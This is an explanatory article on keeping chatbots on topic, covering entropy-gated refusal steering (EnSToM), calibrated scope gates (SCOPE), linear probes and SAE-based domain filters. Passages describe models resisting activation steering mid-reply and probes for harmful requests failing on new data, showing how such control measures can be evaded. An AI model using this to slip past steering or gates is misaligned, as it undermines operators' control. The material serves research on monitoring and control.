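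A model normally predicts the next token only after its last layer, but the same calculation can turn a middle layer's hidden state into probabilities. EnSToM lets the model generate two tokens, averages their entropies at a chosen layer, and computes the steering strength

*C* = 1.5 / (1 + e^(−5*δ*(*H* − 7.5))).

It then adds *Cv* to the hidden states at one layer. The sign *δ* is −1 if off-topic messages have lower average entropy than valid ones at the chosen layer, and +1 if they have higher entropy.

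In Llama-2, off-topic messages have lower entropy at layer 16, so *δ* is −1. The confident prediction then gets a strength of 1.5/(1 + e^−5) = 1.49, and the uncertain one gets 1.5/(1 + e^5) = 0.01. At layer 19, off-topic messages have higher entropy, so *δ* is +1 and the two strengths swap. The rule works almost like an on-off switch, with the strength at layer 16 dropping from 1.10 to 0.40 as the entropy rises from 7.3 to 7.7.

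Suh and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention, the process by which a layer draws on earlier tokens. They argue that at layer 16, an off-topic message concentrates attention on its own unusual words, so the prediction favours a small set of next tokens. A valid message fits the conversation, so attention spreads over the instructions and earlier turns, and the prediction stays broad. A few layers later, attention for the off-topic message spreads out too. They base this account on earlier research and report no attention measurements. The entropy pattern appeared in all nine domains they examined, from banking to travel.

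### Results on banking conversations

The conversations come from a dataset introduced in *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had language models write 1,080 conversations between users and assistants that had detailed instructions, and five off-topic messages, called distractors, for each conversation. For example, the user asks how to get a pilot's license after a chatbot confirms a flight.

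Suh and colleagues used the banking conversations. They built the vector from 100 examples and tested it on 550 off-topic and 550 valid messages from other scenarios. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table gives percentages.

| Model and method | Off-topic refused | Valid answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, prompt only | 28.2 | 93.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, fixed strength | 80 | 70 |
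| Llama-2 7B, entropy from layer 16, steering at layer 15 | 81.0 | 74.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, entropy from layer 16, steering at layer 16 | 70.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, entropy from layer 19, steering at layer 16 | 74.9 | 81.8 |
| Ministral 8B, prompt only | 25 | 98 |
| Ministral 8B, EnSToM at layer 18 | 63 | 91 |

The entropy signal clearly helps. Steering a random 83% of messages at full strength would refuse 71% of off-topic messages, as EnSToM does, but it would answer only about 74% of valid ones, compared with EnSToM's 89.5%. A weaker fixed strength might have narrowed this gap, but the fixed-strength baseline always used the maximum of 1.5.

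EnSToM could still make a chatbot worse for a company whose customers mostly stay on topic. If 95% of 10,000 messages are valid, its best setting correctly refuses about 210 more messages than the prompt alone, but also wrongly refuses about 410 more.

The results depend heavily on the threshold of 7.5. With a threshold of 2 or 4, the model answered 95% of valid messages but refused only 30% to 32% of off-topic ones. At 9, it answered 72% of valid messages, because nearly every message received strong steering. Ministral needed a different layer and a threshold of 3.0. Thresholds set as percentiles might transfer between models more easily. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) uses percentiles of entropy to set the steering strength during reasoning. The strength starts at a minimum when entropy passes a threshold and rises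 to 1 at the top of the distribution. With a threshold at the 80th percentile and a minimum of 0.2, a step at the 90th percentile would get a strength of 0.6.

The maximum steering strength also needs to be chosen carefully. At a strength of 3, Llama-2 repeated the word "initials", and at 5 it produced only line breaks. Even fluent steered replies may be lower in quality, which counting refusals doesn't measure. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of many behaviours, steered replies scored 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones.

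### Ten examples, compared with fine-tuning

The refusal vector needs few examples. With ten examples instead of 100, and steering at layer 16, Llama-2 refused 67% of off-topic messages instead of 71% and answered 90% of valid ones. Vectors built from education, health or insurance conversations worked almost as well on banking, with refusal rates of 64% to 67%. The vector therefore seems to represent declining in general, and the information about which messages are on topic must come from the entropy and the system prompt. The ten examples don't include the labelled examples needed to choose the layer and threshold.

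Suh and colleagues say that EnSToM achieves its gains with little data compared with fine-tuning, but they didn't test a fine-tuned model. Sreedhar and colleagues had already tested one on the same domain, banking. Their 43-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on conversations from other domains, refused 99% of the distractors and answered more than 99% of valid messages. They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, which is closer in size to Suh and colleagues' models, and tested it on harder distractors written by people. It refused 81% of these, up from 16% before training, and still answered 99.5% of valid messages.

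Fine-tuning used far more data, roughly 840 conversations, but seems to have produced a much better chatbot. The comparison is inexact because the base models differ and Sreedhar and colleagues detected refusals by their wording.

Suh and colleagues tested EnSToM only on machine-written distractors, so the evidence for it doesn't cover human-written ones. After a chatbot confirms a flight to Miami, a request for a book recommendation is an abrupt change of subject, while a question about beaches near Miami is a subtle one. People wrote more of the subtle kind, and GPT-4 Turbo refused 74% of machine-written distractors but 53% of human-written ones. If Suh and colleagues' account of attention is right, the question about beaches would fit the conversation well enough to produce high entropy at layer 16, and EnSToM would barely steer the chatbot.

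### When entropy gives the wrong signal

Entropy at layer 16 does not separate off-topic messages from valid ones well by itself. Suh and colleagues report that 89% of off-topic messages received a strength of at least 0.5, but so did 54% of valid ones. A gate that rejected messages based on entropy alone and caught 95% of off-topic ones would therefore also reject at least 54% of valid ones. EnSToM does better because steering only makes a refusal more likely. The model still answered 79% of the valid messages that received a strength of 1 or more.

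The model can make a confident prediction when a message is off topic, such as when a customer asks a bank's chatbot a simple factual question. EnSToM steers strongly in this case if it uses entropy from layer 16, so the model will probably refuse, as it should. If it uses entropy from layer 19, it turns the steering off, and the model will probably answer.

Either version could mistake a valid but unusual message for an off-topic one. This happens if the message's rare words narrow the prediction at layer 16, where EnSToM measures it, or leave the model uncertain at layer 19 in the version that uses that layer. The measurement also covers only two tokens, so it partly reflects how predictable the opening of the reply is, rather than whether the model knows the answer.

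Suh and colleagues' examples include both kinds of error. A chatbot meant to help customers explore insurance products refused to say which documents a life insurance application needs. Another, helping with a personal loan, explained how credit scores work, which the dataset labels off-topic. Many loan applicants would consider it reasonable to ask about credit scores, so some of the measured errors may come from labels that are too strict.

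### A model that returns to the question

Steering may also stop working partway through a reply. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3 70B sometimes recovers from steering mid-reply, which they call endogenous steering resistance.

They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and added the direction of an unrelated SAE feature to the hidden state of every generated token. For each feature, they looked for a steering strength at which the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the replies and split them into attempts wherever the model explicitly started again.

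In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards human body positions. The model began with instructions for standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

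Llama-3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8%, or about 185 replies. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies from the tested models contained a restart. Steering with directions taken from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on SAE features.

The other four models, Llama-3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each improved their answers this way in less than 1% of replies. This is consistent with larger models resisting more, but only one model resisted substantially, and its training also differed from the others'. McKenzie and colleagues also chose its steering layer partly because resistance was easier to see there.

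### What triggers the recovery

Much of the effect comes from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues turned steering off and had the model continue the beginnings of steered, off-topic replies, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted on the same questions in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. So the model can restart without detecting the steering.

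It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Steered replies scored 8.7 on a separate scale when they had no on-topic text to build on, 30.4 when they started with an on-topic passage as long as the model's own correction, and 54.5 with the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might explain the rest, or some internal process might counteract the steering.

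McKenzie and colleagues looked for such a process by comparing SAE features on answers paired with the right question and with the wrong one. They selected 26 features. Setting these to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity had no such effect.

These features detect off-topic answers imperfectly. About half were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, and their automatic labels range from "hesitation and uncertainty markers" to document formatting. On 20 new questions, removing all or part of the set reduced the number of replies that successfully recovered from 12 to between 7 and 9, but these counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

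### Help or hindrance for a confined assistant

A model can sometimes return to its task after a digression, which is encouraging for companies. A short instruction to get back on track after noticing a digression raised Llama-3.3 70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. For Llama-3.1 8B, McKenzie and colleagues report that successful recoveries rose only from 0.4% to 2.2%.

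Training a model to recognise steering doesn't produce the same benefit. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their hidden states, and the best detected 95.5% of cases. But the five models they tested for resistance became easier to steer towards wrong answers, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

The same recovery could undo steering meant to keep a chatbot on topic. In these experiments, the model returned to the user's question. If a customer asks a bank's chatbot for a poem, a model steered to refuse could likewise return to the request, apologize, and write the poem. A system prompt that defines the chatbot's job might instead make refusing the on-task reply, so the outcome could depend on whether the prompt or the user's message has more influence.

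McKenzie and colleagues didn't test whether models resist refusal steering. They excluded abstract features, such as one for rejecting a request diplomatically, because models struggle to recognise such steering as abnormal. This suggests that resistance to refusal steering may be rarer than 3.8%. EnSToM's models are also small, so visible restarts are probably a minor problem compared with the 29% of off-topic messages that Llama-2 answered.

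Models may also counteract steering without any visible restart. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that later layers tend to pull altered hidden states back into regions that natural text produces. Llama-3 8B has neighbouring regions for refusing and complying, and moving a single token's hidden state into the refusal region can make the model refuse a harmless request. Steering that is too weak to cross the boundary may therefore fade in later layers. Finlayson and colleagues set the strength for each input so that the hidden state lands inside the target region. When they steered replies from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than a fixed strength. They haven't tested the method on refusals, but it could set the strength in place of EnSToM's fixed maximum of 1.5 once a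 gate has classified a message as off-topic.

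## Six kinds of boundary tested with calibrated probes

EnSToM's entropy threshold had to be tuned to one model and one layer, and the method doesn't limit how many valid messages the chatbot refuses. SCOPE, the 2026 study that argues for calibrating each gate to its service, addresses this by letting a developer choose an acceptable rate of mistaken rejections and setting the threshold to match. The SCOPE researchers tested these gates on six kinds of boundary, which ranged from separating film reviews from translated sentences to separating two groups of banking questions. This is the most direct test so far of whether a linear probe can read a service's boundary from a model's hidden states.

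### Three ways to score a request

SCOPE leaves the language model unchanged. At every layer, it reads the hidden state of the request's last token and fits a logistic regression to in-scope requests and a development set of out-of-scope ones. The estimated probability that a request with hidden state *h* is out of scope is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. SCOPE keeps whichever layer has the highest AUROC on development data, while older detectors usually use the last layer. The gate increases the model's processing time for a request from 9.6 to 9.8 milliseconds.

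The researchers compared this full linear readout with a simpler one that projects the hidden state onto a single direction. The weights *w* also form a single direction, so the two readouts can differ only in which direction they use, but that choice can greatly affect the AUROC. Suppose in-scope requests average (0, 0) and out-of-scope ones average (2, 2), and both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 in the first number and 1 in the second. The difference of means, (2, 2), weights both numbers equally, so noise in the first number hides most of the signal in the second, and the AUROC is only 0.61. Dividing each component by the variance of that number gives (0.02, 2), which almost ignores the first number and raises the AUROC to 0.92. Logistic regression can learn weights like these from labelled examples.

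A third score, the Mahalanobis distance, ignores the out-of-scope examples. It measures how far a hidden state lies from the average in-scope one, relative to how much in-scope requests normally vary:

*d*(*h*)² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. With the standard deviations above, a request at (10, 0) is at distance 1, which is ordinary, while one at (0, 10) is at distance 10.

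The researchers compared the three scores on Llama 2 using Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 intents, such as reporting a lost card. The full linear readout had an AUROC of 0.96, the single direction 0.70 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.67. Llama 2's hidden states therefore contained most of the information needed to separate the questions, but extracting it required well-fitted weights.

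### A threshold that limits mistaken rejections

SCOPE sets the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs only valid requests for this step. The developer scores *M* valid requests that played no part in fitting the readout, then places the threshold so that a share *ε* of them score above it. The probability that the gate rejects a new valid request is then at most

*ε* + 1/(*M* + 1).

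Suppose *M* is 999 and *ε* is 0.05, so 50 calibration requests score above the threshold. A new valid request from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The gate rejects it only if it lands in the top 51, so the probability of rejection is 51/1,000, or 0.051. With 99 calibration requests, the bound would be 0.06, so a company can get most of the benefit from a fairly small sample.

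The bound is an average over all valid requests. If 4% of a shop's customers write in Spanish and the rest in English, the gate could reject every Spanish message and still reject no more than 5.1% of valid requests overall. The bound also depends on new requests resembling the calibration requests, which may change when the shop launches a product or a news story affects what customers ask. It doesn't cover the share of out-of-scope requests that the gate catches, which depends on how well the score separates valid requests from out-of-scope ones.

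A 5% rate is also high for a service with mostly valid traffic, as the earlier examples with 10,000 requests showed. Lowering *ε* to 0.01 would cut the bound to 0.011, but the gate would then catch fewer out-of-scope requests.

With *ε* set to 0.05, the gates mistakenly rejected between 1.1% and 8.6% of in-scope text across five collections. The highest rate, for banking requests from the CLINC150 collection, is consistent with the bound because the bound applies to the average, which a single small test can exceed. The gates caught between 94% and 100% of out-of-scope requests.

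They also tried thresholds tuned on labelled development data. Four of the five made no mistaken rejections on those data and still caught 93% to 95% of out-of-scope requests. The researchers object, correctly, that such thresholds come with no guarantee, but a company might prefer the results. Suppose an assistant's valid requests are newsgroup posts, and 95% of the 10,000 requests it receives are valid. At the calibrated gate's rates, it would reject 500 requests correctly and about 430 by mistake. At the tuned gate's rates, it would reject 467 correctly and none by mistake, if the gate also makes no mistaken rejections on new requests.

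### Adding up evidence over many requests

A single rejection is only weak evidence of out-of-scope traffic, because the gate also rejects 5% of valid requests. SCOPE therefore also keeps a running score for a whole stream of requests, starting at 1. The system multiplies the score by *p*₁/*p*₀ after each rejection and by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀) after each acceptance, where *p*₀ is the rejection rate for valid traffic and *p*₁ is the rate the developer assumes for out-of-scope traffic.

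If *p*₁ is 0.5 and *p*₀ is 0.05, each rejection multiplies the score by 10 and each acceptance multiplies it by about 0.53. Two rejections in a row bring the score to 100, above a threshold of 20. A rejection, an acceptance and another rejection bring it to about 53, which is also above the threshold.

When all the traffic is valid, the average multiplier is 0.05 · 10 + 0.95 · 0.526 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. A theorem about such processes then guarantees that the score has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the system runs. A developer can therefore check the score after every request without raising the risk of a false alarm, which isn't true of ordinary significance tests. SCOPE's main experiments used stricter settings, with *p*₁ at 0.3 and a threshold of 100. Each rejection then multiplies the score by 6 and each acceptance by about 0.74, so a score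 of 1 passes the threshold after three rejections in a row.

The test is suited to streams that consist mostly of out-of-scope requests. With the stricter settings, the score tends to grow only if the gate's rejection rate *r* satisfies

*r* ln 6 + (1 − *r*) ln 0.74 > 0,

which means that *r* must exceed about 15%. If 5% of a service's traffic is out of scope and the gate catches all of it, along with 5% of the valid requests, it rejects just under 10% of requests in total, and the score tends to shrink. A restaurant could still use the test to detect a script that treats its ordering assistant as a free coding tool, provided it keeps a separate score for each user.

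### Results for the six boundaries

Each of the six tests has an in-scope source of text, a source of rejected examples for fitting the readout and choosing the layer, and a third source reserved for the final evaluation. The table compares the full linear readout with the Mahalanobis distance at the same layer. The "rejected" columns give the percentage of test requests that scored above the calibrated threshold.

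| In scope | Rejected examples in training | Test requests | Linear: AUROC | Linear: rejected | Distance: AUROC | Distance: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentence pairs from a reasoning task | Text from a German–English translation task | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Newsgroup posts | Short factual questions | Sentence pairs from a reasoning task | 0.75 | 40 | 0.84 | 0 |
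| Travel requests | Related requests from the same collection | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94 | 0.99 | 92 |
| 38 banking intents | Banking questions from the out-of-scope side | 39 other banking intents | 0.45 | 4 | 0.70 | 18 |
| The same 38 banking intents | Newsgroup posts | 500 paraphrases of valid questions | 0.60 | 13 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Film reviews | Sentence pairs from a reasoning task | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6 | 0.50 | 5 |

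In the last two rows the test requests are valid, so a good gate should have an AUROC near 0.5 and reject about 5% of them. Both gates pass with the extra film reviews.

The linear gate separated translation-task text from film reviews almost perfectly on all seven models that the researchers tried. These sources differ in style and format as well as subject, so the travel and banking requests provide better evidence that the gate can distinguish topics. Both sets come from CLINC150 and consist of short requests to an assistant, and the linear gate still rejected 94% of the banking requests.

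The newsgroup results show that AUROC can be a misleading basis for choosing a gate. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than the linear readout but rejected none of the sentence pairs. Newsgroup posts vary widely, so some valid posts are probably further from the average than the sentence pairs are. If 84% of valid posts scored below every sentence pair and the other 16% scored above every one, the AUROC would be 0.84, but a threshold that rejected only 5% of valid posts would reject none of the sentence pairs. The linear readout rejected 40% of the sentence pairs, but with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across random seeds, so a developer couldn't rely on it either.

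On the fine split of banking intents, the linear gate rejected only 4% of out-of-scope questions, about as often as it rejects valid ones. The Mahalanobis distance gate rejected 18%. That is slightly more than the 15% needed for the running score to grow, so the score passed its threshold in 76% of that gate's streams. A bank could therefore learn that many of its customers are asking out-of-scope questions even though its gate lets about four fifths of those questions through.

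The distance gate also rejected every paraphrase of a valid banking question. Two other gates that detect unfamiliar hidden states rejected 89% and 73% of them. Calibrating for about 5% mistaken rejections did not prevent this, because the calibration set contained only the original wording. The same problem might occur when customers ask an AI system to polish their messages before sending them.

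### Two different results for Banking77

The linear readout's AUROC of 0.45 on the fine split is surprising, given its 0.96 on Banking77 in the comparison on Llama 2. The choice of model may account for some of the difference. The tests of the six boundaries covered seven models rather than just Llama 2, and in a separate test of three Qwen2.5 models, AUROC generally rose with size. But scores on the fine split were low across the seven models, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

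The source of the training rejections probably matters more. SCOPE's appendix lists the out-of-scope side of Banking77 as the source for the fine split, but its discussion of the results describes the linear readout as a test of whether a direction learned from one representative set of rejections fits the held-out boundary. The 38 permitted intents and 39 rejected ones make up all 77, so a readout trained on examples of the rejected intents should do nearly as well as it did in the comparison on Llama 2. Instead, the readout scored below chance, and its score varied by only 0.01 between random seeds, which suggests that its weights came from a different contrast. Such weights can easily rank the rejected questions slightly lower than the permitted ones.

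If this is right, a bank can use a linear gate to separate closely related questions, but it has to label examples from the other side of that particular boundary. A gate trained to distinguish banking questions from newsgroup posts won't necessarily distinguish a question about a lost card from one about a mortgage.

### How lines and distances fail

A two-dimensional example can reproduce most of these results. Suppose valid requests cluster around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the training rejections lie around (4, 0). A linear gate would have its boundary at *x* = 2, halfway between them, and reject everything to the right. A distance gate might reject everything more than 2 units from (0, 0).

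| Request | Position | Linear gate | Distance gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen out-of-scope topic | (0, 5) | Accepts, wrongly | Rejects |
| Paraphrase of a valid request | (0, 2.5) | Accepts | Rejects, wrongly |
| Nearby out-of-scope topic | (1, 0.5) | Accepts, wrongly | Accepts, wrongly |

The linear gate doesn't use *y* because *y* didn't help to separate the training examples. It therefore correctly accepts the paraphrase, but it also accepts the unseen topic. The distance gate counts any departure from the centre against a request, whatever the cause. Combining the gates doesn't help. Rejecting a request when either gate does would still turn away the paraphrase, and rejecting it only when both do would let the unseen topic through.

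A more varied set of valid examples could help the distance gate. If the developer adds paraphrases and the standard deviation along *y* rises to 2, the Mahalanobis distance of the paraphrase falls to 1.25 and that of the unseen topic to 2.5. A limit of 2 then correctly accepts the paraphrase and rejects the unseen topic. The nearby topic at (1, 0.5) still passes, and the developer would need labelled examples of that topic to know where to set the boundary.

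With thousands of dimensions, small changes in style can affect distance more than a large change of subject. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a valid request from the mean then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A new topic that moves a single entry by 5 adds only 25 to this average, which is hard to notice. A paraphrase that moves every entry by 0.3 adds about 369, or four standard deviations. A linear readout that relied mainly on the entry that changes with topic would detect the new topic easily and hardly react to the paraphrase.

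In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in image models. They argue that distance gates test whether an input has unusual features, when they should test whether it comes from a different source. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most relevant directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the images to reject, and directions that suited one set of unfamiliar images made the gate worse at detecting others.

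Li and colleagues also describe a failure that no choice of threshold can fix. A small network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs much as it represented cats, and the distance gate detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. A language model is trained on text about far more subjects, so it probably represents most topics differently from one another. Gates trained without any rejected examples, covered in the next section, rely on these differences.

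### What "encoded linearly" can mean

SCOPE's results support different answers to whether models encode topic boundaries linearly. The answer depends on whether both sides of the boundary have labels, whether one direction captures the change, whether the boundary extends to unseen topics, and whether the model uses the distinction.

Claims that a model represents a feature linearly usually need more detail. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such a claim can be tested only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. In one of their examples, linear probes on the hidden states of a small model trained on the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The same information about the board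 looked nonlinear under one set of labels and linear under another. A company's list of permitted services may likewise not match the distinctions that a model makes.

**Separable with labels.** The evidence for this kind of separability is strong. Flat surfaces separated Banking77 questions on Llama 2 and separated travel requests from banking requests. Earlier studies found the same for STEM questions and scientific topics.

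In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect requests that break company policies or regulations in fields such as finance, law and human resources. They trained each classifier on 250 acceptable and 250 unacceptable requests, and used another 100 to choose the layer. On Llama-3.2 3B, logistic regression achieved an F1 score of 0.99 for finance and 0.98 for law, but only 0.80 to 0.83 for social media.

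More examples made little difference on that model. On ToxiGen, a set of subtly hateful statements, its F1 score was 0.74 with 100 examples of each kind, 0.76 with 250 and 0.77 with 5,000. CAST also needed few examples, and again there was no fine-tuned model trained on the same examples for comparison.

Separability is a weak claim, though, because groups are easy to separate in a high-dimensional space. Suppose three intents have average hidden states (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Giving each permitted intent a weight of −1 and each rejected one a weight of +1 separates the two groups, however the company divides the intents. With 77 intents and thousands of dimensions, weights that separate the groups usually exist too. A linear gate can therefore enforce an arbitrary list of services even if the model has no representation of that list.

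The words in a request may be enough to classify it as well. Ermellino and colleagues also tested BERT, an older and much smaller language model. A classifier on BERT's word vectors, before the first layer had combined them with their context, had an AUROC of 0.97 for education policies and 0.98 for human resources. A gate that works this well from vocabulary alone is usable, but its success is little evidence that the model has understood the policy.

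Saying that one direction captures a boundary is a stronger claim, since it requires that roughly the same change to a hidden state turns any in-scope request into an out-of-scope one. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that successful probes don't guarantee such a consistent direction. SCOPE's single-direction gate accumulated strong evidence on broad boundaries but did worse on fine ones, as the drop from 0.96 to 0.70 on Banking77 also suggests.

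There is little reason to expect one direction to represent everything outside a job. If flight bookings lie at (0, 0) and four other subjects lie at (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), no straight line separates flight bookings from all four, because moving away from one subject means moving towards another. Extra dimensions often make a dividing surface possible, but each subject may still lie in its own direction from the permitted requests. Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for every field, so their results don't establish one direction shared by all the fields, although their title refers to "a single direction".

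A gate for a real service depends most on transfer to unseen topics, and the evidence for that transfer is weakest on the hardest cases. SCOPE's linear readout transferred to text in a very different format, and it also transferred from related requests to banking requests. It transferred unreliably to the sentence pairs and not at all to the fine split.

Probes for harmful requests can fail just as badly. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that these probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets. A probe whose accuracy falls close to zero is worse than guessing, because it must have learned a cue that points the wrong way on the new data. Training on more varied examples of what to reject can help, as it did for the IBM probe.

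In *Structured but Silent* (October 2026), Choo, Song and colleagues tested a boundary based on what a request requires, regardless of its subject. They trained one linear probe to predict whether a request needs outside information, another whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and another whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. A shop could use the last probe for an assistant that is allowed to look up orders but not cancel them.

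Choo and colleagues trained the probes on 1,600 requests to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Half of the requests came in groups that covered all eight combinations of requirements within one scenario, so the requirements couldn't be predicted from the subject alone. On 920 test requests, including 400 from subject areas held back from that part of the training data, the probes predicted all three requirements correctly 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. A classifier that used only words and pairs of words was correct 83% of the time.

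Misleading wording reduced the probes' accuracy to between 58% and 62%, and the word-based classifier's to 39%. In one such request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a need to check live stock, but the request already contains the answer. The probes evidently learned something beyond vocabulary but still relied on vocabulary for many requests. All eight combinations also appeared in training, so the study tests familiar boundaries in new subject areas rather than a new kind of request.

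A probe can succeed by reading information that has no effect on the model's reply. When Choo and colleagues asked the same models to classify the requests in words, with four examples in the prompt, the models got all three requirements right only 54% to 69% of the time. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 1,600 examples, but Delcourt and colleagues found a similar gap with STEM questions.

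Only changing the hidden states and observing the reply can settle whether the model uses a direction. Ermellino and colleagues describe their test as causal, but they fed the altered hidden states back into the probe rather than the language model. If the probe's score is *w* · *h* + *b*, moving *h* by *α* against the direction of *w* always changes the score to

*w* · *h* + *b* − *α*‖*w*‖.

A request with a score of 6 and weights of length 2 will cross the boundary once *α* exceeds 3. Random directions hardly change the score because they are nearly at right angles to *w*. The near-total reversal that Ermellino and colleagues report follows from this arithmetic and would occur even if the language model did not use the direction at all.

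Experiments that alter the model's computation find only a weak connection between what a probe detects and what affects the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma 2 9B. They ranked SAE features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly they affected the output, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for matching the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

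In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) could read the broader field of a research topic from its hidden state in 53% to 69% of cases across four Llama and Qwen models. When they subtracted the direction for that field and added the direction for another, the model came to favour the new field in only 12% to 19% of cases. The same procedure made the model favour a different country or region for a place in 55% to 65% of cases, so how far a model uses such a direction depends on the subject.

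This matters less for a gate than for steering, because a gate only has to read the hidden state and can block a request whether or not the model would have used the same information. A developer who wants to turn a gate's direction into a steering vector would first have to check that adding it changes the model's replies, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal.

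## Gates that learn only from permitted requests

A linear probe works best when its training data include the kinds of request it must reject. A company can rarely collect a representative sample of these, but it usually has examples of legitimate customer requests. A gate can learn from these examples alone and reject requests that differ too much from them.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI safety. They argue that lists of known threats always lag behind new ones, while safe requests occupy a fairly compact region that a developer can model directly. They turned about 40,000 ordinary requests into vectors with three text-embedding models and flagged new texts that fell outside the region. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, their gate had an FPR@95 of 2%, compared with 75% for the best competing method. But the safe texts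 were instructions to an assistant, so the gate may partly have learned to tell instructions from tweets.

Permitted examples alone don't show which differences matter. Suppose all of a bank's examples are polite questions in English about current accounts. A message in Spanish, an angry message and a question about share trading each differ from the examples in one respect, but nothing in the examples shows that only the question about shares is out of scope. SCOPE's distance gate made this kind of mistake when it rejected every paraphrase of a valid question.

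More examples don't always solve the problem. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that a family of methods that compress their input must fail when their learning objective is statistically independent of the labels that define the permitted set. For example, if a representation records only a request's subject, a gate that relies on it cannot allow questions about orders while rejecting instructions to cancel them.

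### Following features from layer to layer

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a gate from SAE features, partly so that a developer could inspect the reasons for its decisions. They used the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma 2 and, for each layer, an existing SAE with about 16,000 features.

At each layer, the gate averages every feature's activity over all the tokens in a text. It removes features that are active in a large share of general text, since these carry little information about the subject. From the rest, it keeps the ten features with the highest averages and discards the values, which reduces each layer to a list of ten features.

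From permitted texts, the gate learns which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. It estimates the probability that feature *j* follows feature *i* as

*p*(*j* | *i*) = (*C*(*i*, *j*) + *α*) / (*N*(*i*) + *αD*).

Here *C*(*i*, *j*) is the number of permitted texts with feature *i* in the top ten at one layer and feature *j* in the top ten at the next. *N*(*i*) is the sum of *C*(*i*, *j*) over all *j*, *D* is the number of features in the SAE, and *α* is a constant that stops unseen pairs from getting a probability of zero.

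Suppose an SAE has ten features, the gate keeps two per layer, and *α* is 1. A loan feature appears in 20 permitted texts, each with two features at the next layer, so *N* is 40. If an interest-rate feature follows the loan feature in 19 of those texts, its probability is (19 + 1)/(40 + 10) = 0.4. A recipe feature that never follows the loan feature gets (0 + 1)/(40 + 10) = 0.02.

The gate scores a new text by averaging −ln *p* over all pairs of features in adjacent layers. The familiar pair contributes 0.92 and the unseen one 3.91. With two features per layer, there are four pairs between adjacent layers, so two familiar pairs and two unseen ones would give an average of 2.41. The real gate has 100 pairs between adjacent layers and averages over all the model's layers.

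These counts probably need many examples. Two adjacent layers have about 256 million possible pairs of features, and a single text contains only 100 of them. An unusual but valid request may therefore contain many pairs that never occurred in training.

### What the steps add

Shaheen and Mendelson first looked for the layers where texts on the same subject have the most features in common. They scored each pair of texts by dividing the number of shared top-ten features by the number of distinct features in the two lists. Two texts that share five features would score 5/15, or 0.33. In the 2B model, scores were low in the early layers, highest in the middle ones (within roughly layers 6 to 18 of 26), and lower again near the end, where features depend more on the individual text.

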